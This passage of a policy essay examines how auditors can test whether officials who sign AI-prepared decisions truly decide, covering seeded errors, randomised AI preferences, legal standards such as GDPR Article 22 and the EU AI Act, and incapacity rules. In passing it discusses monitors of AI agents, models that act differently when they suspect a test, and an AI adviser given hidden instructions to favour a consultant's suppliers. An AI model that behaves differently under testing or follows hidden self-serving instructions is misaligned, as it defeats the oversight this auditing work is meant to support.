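In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose a similar measure for the most consequential decisions at AI companies, such as whether to deploy a new model. Regulators would learn the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that the responsible people override. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has already planted faults to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who are supposed to catch what those monitors miss.

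An auditor can create a seeded error by adapting the procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which concerns AI judgement in science. The auditor independently works out the correct answer to a case, keeps a verified copy, and introduces a single fault. For example, the altered version of a benefits file might give an income above the legal limit while the AI's draft still recommends payment. Because the file has only one fault, the auditor can tell what an official who approves the payment missed.

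The same procedure can be used to compare an ordinary review with one in which the reviewer knows she is looking for errors. If she normally catches two errors in ten but catches nine in ten after a warning, she can recognise them but usually doesn't look. If she catches two in ten both times, she may not understand the files well enough, and more time alone would not help.

A pass shows that the official reads closely enough to find faults of that kind and is willing to refuse, but not that she would notice a missing document or that she chooses for herself among sound options. The auditor also needs to count how many good files she refuses. A pass is less informative if the faults are easy to find. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of false items that represent what screeners need to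 find.

#### Randomised preferences

For this test, an auditor selects cases in which the official may lawfully choose either of two outcomes. A coin toss determines which one the AI will favour, and the AI argues for it under the same honesty rules as in Anthropic's experiment. The auditor then calculates the flip rate.

A flip rate near zero means that the AI's preference did not settle these choices. It does not prove that the official settled them, so the auditor also needs the measure of human influence. The result could be falsely reassuring if the AI argued less forcefully in the test than it normally does. The test also cannot show which way the system leans in ordinary use, because the coin replaces that leaning. It covers only cases with real discretion, which may be a small part of an agency's work.

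#### A decision recorded before the AI's is seen

The official reads the original file without the AI's recommendation and records her decision. She then sees the recommendation and makes a final decision. The auditor counts how often she kept her first decision when it differed from the recommendation.

Counting how often the official and the AI agree would be a mistake. If each approves 90% of applications, they will agree in 82% of cases even if neither considers the merits, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

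An official passes if she has views of her own and keeps the well-founded ones. Writing down a first answer is not enough, since participants in the heart-sound trial often gave up correct first answers. She also shouldn't win every disagreement, because the AI will sometimes be right. The test does not measure independence if an AI system selected the documents in the "original" file, or if she quietly asks another AI system for help. She may also take more care than usual when she knows someone will compare her decision.

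#### An unaided interview

An auditor picks some of the official's recent decisions at random and asks her about them without letting her consult an AI system or prepared notes. The official may see the original documents, because the test is not meant to measure her memory for names. The auditor can ask, for example, what the strongest point on the other side was and which fact would have changed her mind. Turner sets himself a similar standard: before he puts his name to an analysis, he should be able to explain how the conclusions might change under alternative choices.

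When an auditor asks an official to explain her past decisions, the auditor should include a few that the official never handled. If she confidently explains one of those, she is inventing her reasons, and the auditor should give her other answers less weight.

An official who passes the interview understands the cases, but the AI may still have made the choices. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement. Experience had mainly made the agents better at explaining their choices. A conscientious official could also fail the interview because she has forgotten the case, so the auditor should interview her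 within a day or two.

#### A refusal followed to its end

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, detecting errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether her interventions work. The other four tests reveal little about interventions, so they might miss cases where an official finds every fault but still changes nothing.

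An auditor can check whether an official's refusals take effect by choosing several genuine ones and tracing what happened outside the institution, since the software's own record of a refusal is not enough. If she refused a payment, the auditor asks the bank a month later whether the money arrived. If she rejected a contract, the auditor checks that the company did not get it under another file number.

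Speed also matters, because a refusal can work and still come too late. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that.

If an official's refusals hold, the official has a working veto over cases of that kind. But staff might honour small refusals and work around an important one. They will probably honour any refusal they know an auditor is following, so past refusals make a better test than a staged one.

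### How many trials are enough

Suppose an official misses all n seeded errors in a test. If she has a probability p of catching each error, independently of the others, the probability that she misses them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor can find the 95% upper confidence limit on p by setting this probability to 5% and solving for p. When p is small, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

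| Seeded errors, none caught | True catch rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An official who catches 10% of errors has only about a 4% chance of catching none in 30 trials. If she catches all 30, her true miss rate is probably below 10%, which may be good enough for parking permits but not for a power station.

Results in the middle are less precise. An official who catches 15 of 30 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 31% to 69%. Measuring flip rates also takes many cases. With 100 cases, 50 for each preference, the margin of error can reach 20 percentage points either way. A test of that size can detect an adviser that settles most decisions but not one that settles only a few.

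Comparing one reviewer with another takes even more trials, because some planted faults are harder to catch than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, but only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. For results that affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula they tested, reaching 0.8 and 0.9 would take about 170 and 390 images per screener, respectively.

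### An audit of one agency head

Imagine an agency that gives grants to repair flood-damaged homes. An AI system prepares every decision, and the head of the agency signs 2,000 of them in a quarter, or about 31 each working day. She has agreed to unannounced tests. At the end of the quarter, outside auditors have these results:

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 30 invented applications, each with one disqualifying fact | She refused none |
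| Seeded errors with a warning | 10 more invented applications | She refused 8 |
| Randomised preferences | 100 real grants that she could pay in one sum or in two instalments | She paid one sum in 46 of 50 cases when the AI favoured it, and in 6 of 50 when it favoured instalments |
| Decision recorded first | 40 of those 100 grants | She disagreed with the AI in 20 and kept her first choice in 4 |
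| Unaided interview | 8 recent decisions and 2 she had never seen | She explained 6 of the 8 well and recognised that the other 2 were not hers |
| Refusals followed | 12 real refusals | 11 held |

The 40 invented applications are 2% of the reviewer's workload, within the range that airports use in similar tests. She missed all of the first 30, so she probably catches fewer than 10% of such faults in her normal work. After a warning she caught most of them, so she can recognise a disqualifying fact. She may be short of time, or she may trust the system too much to check.

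The flip rate is 92 − 12 = 80 percentage points, plus or minus about 12. She followed the AI in 90 of the 100 cases, as the formula predicts. Her own first choice was the final decision in 4 of the 20 disagreements. With so few disagreements, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, but it is probably less than half.

The interview alone would have suggested that she was in charge. She knows the rules and can discuss individual homes. Her refusals also take effect, although the twelfth family received its money after a colleague approved the same application, unchanged, the next day. The auditors should find out why the colleague approved it.

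The auditors can reasonably conclude that the AI system settles most of the choices they tested, while the agency head still has the knowledge and power to overrule it. The agency's incapacity rule should determine what follows from that result. The auditors should be careful about extending the conclusion to unusual cases. The agency head might read very large grants with great care, for example, but if only 20 of the 2,000 grants are that large, 30 invented applications modelled on randomly chosen grants would have about a 74% chance of including no large one. The auditors could model some of the invented applications on large grants next quarter.

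### Decisions too rare to sample

Some very important decisions come up only a few times a year, or once in a career. Suppose an AI company makes 12 major deployment decisions a year and its auditors add one false proposal for each real one. The auditors would need two and a half years to reach 30 trials, and by then the people and the AI system would probably have changed. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of fatal flaws, the auditors would need about 300 trials without a miss.

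Rehearsals can provide some of the missing evidence. A minister could work through an invented emergency with the AI system she would use in a real one, and auditors could plant a fault in its advice. But she would know that no lives were at stake, and a real emergency might not resemble the rehearsal. Routine work is also weak evidence of what happens in an emergency, because people may check advice more carefully when the stakes are high or defer to it more when they are frightened. Emergency decisions are rare enough that auditors can instead examine each one in full, starting with what the office-holder thought before she saw the AI's advice.

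Errors that reviewers have already let through are another source of evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-produced work, how serious it was, whether a person had reviewed the work, how much AI helped with that review, and when the defect was found. This method uses real defects, so nobody has to be deceived. But the record contains only defects that someone eventually found, and it might include nothing comparable to a disastrous decision until after one has been made.

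### The dangers of false cases

If a reviewer approves a false case, public money might be paid out on an invented application, or a planted software fault might reach customers. The auditors therefore need a way to stop every seeded file before it takes effect, and that safeguard should not depend on the official or AI system they are testing. They should never plant a fault in a real applicant's file, because if they forget to remove it, that person could lose a home or medical treatment.

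Randomised preferences involve real people more directly, since a coin toss may help decide what they receive. In the flood agency, this is tolerable because both ways of paying are lawful and a family could ask for the other one. Whether a family gets a grant should not depend on a coin toss, so for decisions like that the auditors could use copies of closed cases.

Officials deserve to know that tests will happen, even if they don't know when. Airport screeners, for example, know that false images are used to measure their performance. A more serious danger is that a reviewer who expects tests might dismiss a real emergency as one of them. She must treat every case as real until the auditors tell her otherwise, which they should do quickly.

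### Reviewers and AI systems that recognise a test

*Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, explains that security officers learn to detect the testers' methods consistently, and the testers then start again with harder tests. An agency's officials could likewise learn that invented applicants always have new email addresses, or that the fault in a test case is usually in the income figure.

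Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect real errors, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Failing is therefore stronger evidence than passing. An auditor can check for this effect by comparing the official's score on seeded errors with her record on real ones. If she catches 90% of the seeded errors but later checks show that she caught only 20% of the real ones, she has probably learned to spot the tests.

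An AI system that recognised a false file could also spoil the result by writing a more careful summary than usual or warning the official. Anthropic says that its checks are far from enough to rule out subtler forms of this awareness in its models. Auditors can reduce the risk by letting the AI prepare an ordinary case, then planting the fault in its draft before the official sees it. The system then has nothing unusual to notice unless the official asks it about the draft.

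### Who should run the tests

Senator Fall's visit to Woodrow Wilson failed partly because the White House staff arranged it. Neither an official's own staff nor the company that supplies the AI system should choose the cases for her audit, since both have an interest in the result. The auditors also should not use that AI system to select the cases or mark the answers.

Pistillo and colleagues want independent third parties or government assessors to examine what AI companies report about human control. They note that voluntary access has limits even when the outsiders are independent. During METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, for example, a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway. Auditors are in a stronger position if they have a legal right to the records, choose the timing and can publish the result without the institution's approval.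 Someone other than the person being tested should decide whether to rehire the auditors.

Outside auditors need help from inside the agency to place a false file in the queue, and any insider who knows about it could warn the official. A small agency might have only two or three people with the necessary access. The auditors could reduce the risk by telling one technician when to insert a sealed batch, but not which files are false.

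The tests also let auditors influence real decisions, just as an operator can, because they can insert files, alter drafts and set the AI's preferences. A dishonest auditor could favour a contractor and claim the change was part of a test. The institution should log everything the auditors change, end their access when the audit is over, and have a second outside body check that no false cases or altered settings remain.

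## What the law counts as real human involvement

Courts usually have a complaint from someone harmed by a decision and the institution's statement that a person made it, but rarely the results of tests like these. Such disputes have the longest history in data protection law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea of requiring human involvement to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

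### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

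Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having a person approve each decision without reviewing it. European regulators ruled this out in guidelines they adopted in 2017. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* notes that employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles do not take a company outside Article 22.

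A finding of human involvement can depend heavily on evidence, as it did in a dispute between Uber and four of its drivers. Uber had closed their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company told the court that a specialised team investigated each warning and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

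In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced those decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* says Uber did not show that its review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver first.

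The lower court had relied on a description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that it had mattered in each case. An interview does not prove that anyone reconsidered, but it could have produced facts that the software lacked. Uber also lost because it could not show what its staff had done, not because the drivers proved that the staff had done nothing. A careful agency with poor records could lose the same way.

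In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Some were temporary, after suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and others were permanent, after persistently low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which received the drivers' complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute decisions (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026). Proving that no human took part is easier than proving that a human took part and did nothing useful, so the fine gives little indication of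 how regulators would treat an official who signs everything.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked the agency how it had scored her. SCHUFA answered that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, nobody had made an automated decision about her, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender could say that its own staff had.

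The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court reasoned, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them if the score counted only as a preparatory step, and that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

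The ruling comes close to distinguishing formal from real authority. The bank had the right to decide, but the court also looked at whose output determined the result. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that this brings suppliers of scores within Article 22, and that the court treated the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company that sells recommendations to a benefits agency might therefore be legally making the agency's decisions, even if someone else signs them.

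The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as the decision. Refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" is only limited evidence of reliance, because a loan officer who judged every application on its merits would probably refuse many of the same people. An auditor could test for reliance by measuring whether changing the score changes the outcome, but the ruling does not require this. The CJEU sent the case back to a German court to decide whether national law allowed the scoring.

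In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Rijo reports that a company claiming a trade secret must put the claim before the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. A person could learn from such an explanation how the software weighed her income, but not whether an official read her file.

### Britain's definition and its draft guidance

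Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then rewrote Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on February 5, 2026, and Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

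This gives organisations less reason to pretend that a human decided, because most automated decisions are no longer unlawful. They still have some reason to, since a company that can point to a meaningful reviewer also avoids the safeguards.

The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what a meaningfully involved person should do or have:

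- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The person should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did.

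These criteria cover most of what an office-holder needs for real authority, but they leave out whether she can judge the case independently of the system. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment could arguably have met all five. They had the training, the data and a free choice, yet the agent's randomly assigned opinions still determined most of their analysis. The Act does require organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, meaning automated predictions about a person. The ICO says that reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

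On November 13, 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. In May, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. The Act also lets ministers declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a given procedure does or does not count as meaningful involvement. A government could use that power to close a loophole, or to approve a weak procedure that its own departments rely on.

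The same Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. It treats their decisions as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have objected to every case but never opened one would apparently be enough to meet that standard.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Baum and Laux argue that overseeing a system is a structurally different role from taking part in a decision, which is the test under the GDPR. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must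 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Developers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output. The provision is unusual in that it recognizes that a competent person with full authority may still fail as a check. But awareness is a weak remedy, because an official who has taken a course on automation bias can still accept a wrong recommendation. The article does not require anyone to measure whether officials resist the bias.

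The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement. The Act lists the qualities the person needs but leaves the choice to an employer with an interest in cheap, fast approval. McClune also cites a report that contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. In such a case, an employer's records could show that a trained person did the review when another AI had done it.

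These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the EU adopted a revised timetable in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives August 2, 2028.

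| Rule | What it requires of the human | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A review by someone able to change the decision, if the decision is to escape the restriction | In force |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "Meaningful" involvement, if the decision is to escape the safeguards | In force, with guidance still in draft |
| UK rule for intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | In the 2025 Act |
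| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Three cases of hurried or passive review

#### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three categories. A clerk asked each person questions, and the software used the answers to assign a category. The category determined what help the person could get. People in the third category, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little. The ministry called the software an aid and left the final say to the clerk.

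The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the computer's choice in 0.58% of cases. The reasons researchers reported are better evidence than the low rate itself. Clerks lacked time, worried about how supervisors would react, and often assumed the computer was more objective. An official who fears trouble for changing a result has only formal authority to change it.

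Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling scheme in 2018, after a complaint from the country's human rights commissioner, and the government abandoned it in 2019. The tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, set out which personal data the scheme used. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the clerks had been making the decisions.

#### Cigna's denied claims

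In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on the list of those for which Cigna would pay for the treatment, and the doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 claims took about ten seconds.

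Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple tool for matching billing codes, used no AI and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the review came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. A patient could still be left with the bill.

On the reported figures, Cigna's doctors would fail the ICO's requirement to consider the relevant data in each case, although British law does not apply to them. Cigna's explanation still makes the legal tests harder to apply. The ICO says that a shop which decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made a human decision, and the till merely applies it. Cigna could similarly argue that people decided these claims when they wrote the list of billing codes. But such a list cannot take account of an unusual patient, and a doctor's signature on a denial suggests that a doctor considered whether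 that patient needed the treatment.

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed. Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own circumstances. The requirement to consider the patient's circumstances matters more than the requirement that a professional decide, because Cigna's denials already had doctors' names on them.

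#### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the officers, the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, but the main check was whether the target was a man, which would miss any man marked by mistake.

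The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that an attack would comply with international law. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described what they did and the military described its rules. Records of what each analyst opened, and for how long, would help settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

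The EU's AI Act would not cover a system like this even if a European army used it, because the Act exempts military uses. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Like the GDPR and the AI Act, they set no minimum time for review. That is sensible, because 20 seconds may be enough for a simple question but far too little for a complex file.

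### Who answers for the decision

#### Shadow and de facto directors

Company law has long covered people who run a business without formally sitting on its board. Britain's Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. A de facto director is someone who does a director's job without a valid appointment. Shadow directors owe the company a director's duties as far as those duties can apply to them, and both kinds of director may have to pay if they let a failing company run up further losses. The appointed directors remain responsible as well.

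An AI system cannot be a shadow director because the law recognises only people and organisations as persons, but its operator might be. Suppose a consultant writes the hidden instructions for a company's AI adviser, telling it to favour suppliers he owns. For two years, the board approves whatever the adviser recommends. The consultant has influenced a regular pattern of decisions, and the Court of Appeal held in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (1999) that a shadow director need not control all of a company's affairs or give formal orders. But the directors didn't know about his instructions, so he could argue that they were accustomed to following the software, not him.

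It is much harder to argue that an ordinary vendor directs a company's board, because the vendor sells the same product to thousands of companies and may know nothing about any particular decision. The Act also protects people who only give advice in a professional capacity, although it is unclear whether selling an AI adviser counts. A vendor would come closer to being a de facto director if its staff negotiated contracts and approved payments through the system while the appointed directors did nothing.

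Other ways to hold the vendor liable are also limited. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, cover software, but mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would usually not cover a wrongly refused loan. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. Wilson and colleagues note that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have encouraged companies to describe their systems as having a human in the loop.

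#### The moral crumple zone

If the law cannot reach the operator, the blame may fall on the person who signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. Their controls or training had left them poorly equipped to understand what the automation was doing.

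In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company, and in 2020 they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent.

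Laws on meaningful review could make such outcomes more common. An agency that complies with Article 26 will have a file showing that its reviewer had competence, training and authority. After a disaster, the agency could use that file to argue that the reviewer should have caught the mistake, even if it gave her only 30 seconds for each case. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. He argues that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

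Excusing every signer would let officials approve anything and blame the software. An official who signs without reading the files, and says nothing while applicants rely on her signature, bears some responsibility for the deception. An official who reported the problem to a manager who did nothing should bear less. In the Polish case, it would also make sense to ask how supervisors treated any clerk who disagreed with the computer.

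### Decisions that affect nobody in particular

Article 22 protects people only from decisions about them as individuals. It would not restrict a finance ministry that let an AI system settle its budget, or a company's board that approved every merger its AI adviser proposed. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses has a similar gap. It includes systems that help judges interpret the law, but not systems that advise a cabinet on spending or a board on strategy. Someone who controlled a system that advises a cabinet or board could have far more power than someone who controlled a lender's credit scores.

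Even where Article 22 applies, it covers one decision at a time. An official might properly review every benefit claim while an AI system wrote the eligibility rules, chose which claims to investigate and proposed her staff's targets. Each applicant would then get a real human decision under a policy that came from the system.

Shadow directorship does concern who governs an institution, but it applies only to companies, and courts often consider it only after a company has failed. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director, which ensures that a human holds formal authority but not that they use it. Government has no close equivalent to shadow directorship. Nobody could have sued Edith Wilson as a shadow president, and the senators who suspected her had no legal procedure for establishing that her husband had stopped governing or deciding who should take over.

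## Rules for declaring an office-holder incapable

After Woodrow Wilson's stroke, nobody had a clear right to declare him unable to act. An incapacity rule prevents this by specifying who may declare an office-holder unable to act, on what evidence, and who acts instead. Although countries wrote these rules with illness in mind, parts of them would also suit an official who is healthy but no longer makes the decisions she signs.

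### Five parts of an incapacity rule

A complete rule must specify who may raise the question of incapacity, what evidence counts, who decides, who acts in the meantime, and how the office-holder returns to office.

| | US, Section 3 | US, Section 4 | UK, Regency Act | France, Article 7 | Algeria, former Article 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises it | The president | The vice president and a Cabinet majority | Any three of five named people | The government | The Constitutional Council |
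| Evidence | The president's own word | None specified | Must include doctors' evidence | None specified | "All appropriate means" |
| Who decides | The president | Those who raised it, then Congress if they and the president disagree | The same three or more people | The Constitutional Council, by absolute majority | The Council unanimously, then two-thirds of Parliament |
| Who acts | The vice president | The vice president | The next in line to the throne | The president of the Senate | The president of the upper house |
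| How the office-holder returns | By letter | By letter, unless two-thirds of both houses of Congress keep him out | By a new declaration of the same kind | The article gives no procedure | By recovering within 45 days |

The two American sections belong to the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967. Section 3 works well for planned absences. According to the Congressional Research Service, George W. Bush handed his powers to his vice president for a little over two hours in 2002, and again in 2007, while he was sedated for a colonoscopy. But Section 3 works only if the president knows he is about to be incapable and admits it.

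Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment covers a president who cannot or will not step aside. The vice president and at least 8 of the 15 department heads send Congress a declaration, and the vice president takes over at once. If the president writes that he is well, they have four days to object. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide. The president gets his powers back unless two-thirds of each house votes against him, so with all 100 senators voting, 34 are enough to restore him.

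The amendment's drafters chose the vice president and Cabinet because they work closely with the president and should notice his condition, but that closeness also makes them hesitate. A commission quoted by the Congressional Research Service expected Cabinet members to be "overly reluctant to acknowledge publicly" any deficiency in a president. Another commentator thought a timid vice president more likely than an aggressive one, since he would gain the president's powers and could look disloyal. As of 2018, nobody had used Section 4. Congress may give the Cabinet's role to another body, but only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

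The UK Parliament's *Regency Act 1937* does more to separate the people who decide from the person who benefits. It gives the decision to the monarch's spouse, the Lord Chancellor, the Speaker of the House of Commons and two senior judges. The spouse has only one of the five votes, so could not block a declaration as Edith Wilson could. The heir who would become regent has no vote. A regent also can't approve a change to the order of succession, and the same procedure can remove a regent who becomes incapable. These rules are easier to arrange for a monarch with little political power, because a mistaken declaration would do less damage.

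Under the Assemblée nationale's text of France's *Constitution*, a court-like council decides whether the president is incapable, but only the government, which the president appoints, can ask it to. Algeria avoided that problem by letting its Constitutional Council meet without a request, as the Constitute Project's *Algeria 1989 (reinst. 1996, rev. 2016)* shows. The council then had to find unanimously that a "serious and lasting illness" had left the president "totally unable" to do his job.

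Requiring unanimity makes incapacity hard to declare, even when it is real. If each member independently had a 90% chance of recognising a real incapacity and voting accordingly, all 12 members of the Algerian council would agree in only 0.9¹² = 28% of such cases, while at least three of the five people in the British procedure would agree in 99%. The British procedure is more likely to declare a healthy leader incapable. If each person had a 10% chance of wrongly voting against a healthy leader, at least three of five would do so in about 0.9% of cases, and all 12 almost never. In practice the votes would not be independent, because members may owe their posts to the same president or fear the same army.

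Algeria never applied Article 102 to Abdelaziz Bouteflika in the six years between his stroke and his resignation. When the idea of using it gained support in 2019, the Middle East Eye article *Algeria* argued that the regime would be misusing the procedure to sacrifice him and keep control of the election that followed.

### Ministers who would not act

Nigeria's president, Umaru Yar'Adua, left for a hospital in Saudi Arabia on November 23, 2009, with a serious heart condition. Nigeria's constitution let the vice president, Goodluck Jonathan, act for him as soon as Yar'Adua wrote to Parliament that he was away or unable to work. Yar'Adua sent no letter, and the constitution did not say what should happen in that case.

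Under Section 144 of the Nigerian Constitution, *Permanent incapacity of President or Vice-President*, two-thirds of the cabinet could declare the president incapable, and if a medical panel confirmed it, he would lose office for good. The panel could examine him only after the ministers had voted. The ministers owed their jobs to him, and VOA reported that in December they unanimously rejected calls for him to step down or prove his fitness.

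The courts did not resolve the matter. In mid-January a judge ruled that Jonathan could carry out presidential functions, but not as acting president. According to JURIST's *Nigeria court orders cabinet to pass resolution on president's ability to govern* (2010), the same court gave the cabinet 14 days on January 22 to decide whether Yar'Adua could govern, with evidence from five doctors. Five days later the ministers resolved unanimously that he could. None of them had publicly claimed to have spoken to him in recent weeks, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nigeria Cabinet backs ailing Yar'Adua* (2010), and it was unclear what medical evidence they had used. The court then held that Yar'Adua had no duty to hand over his powers, JURIST reported in *Nigeria court rules president not required to transfer power to VP* (2010).

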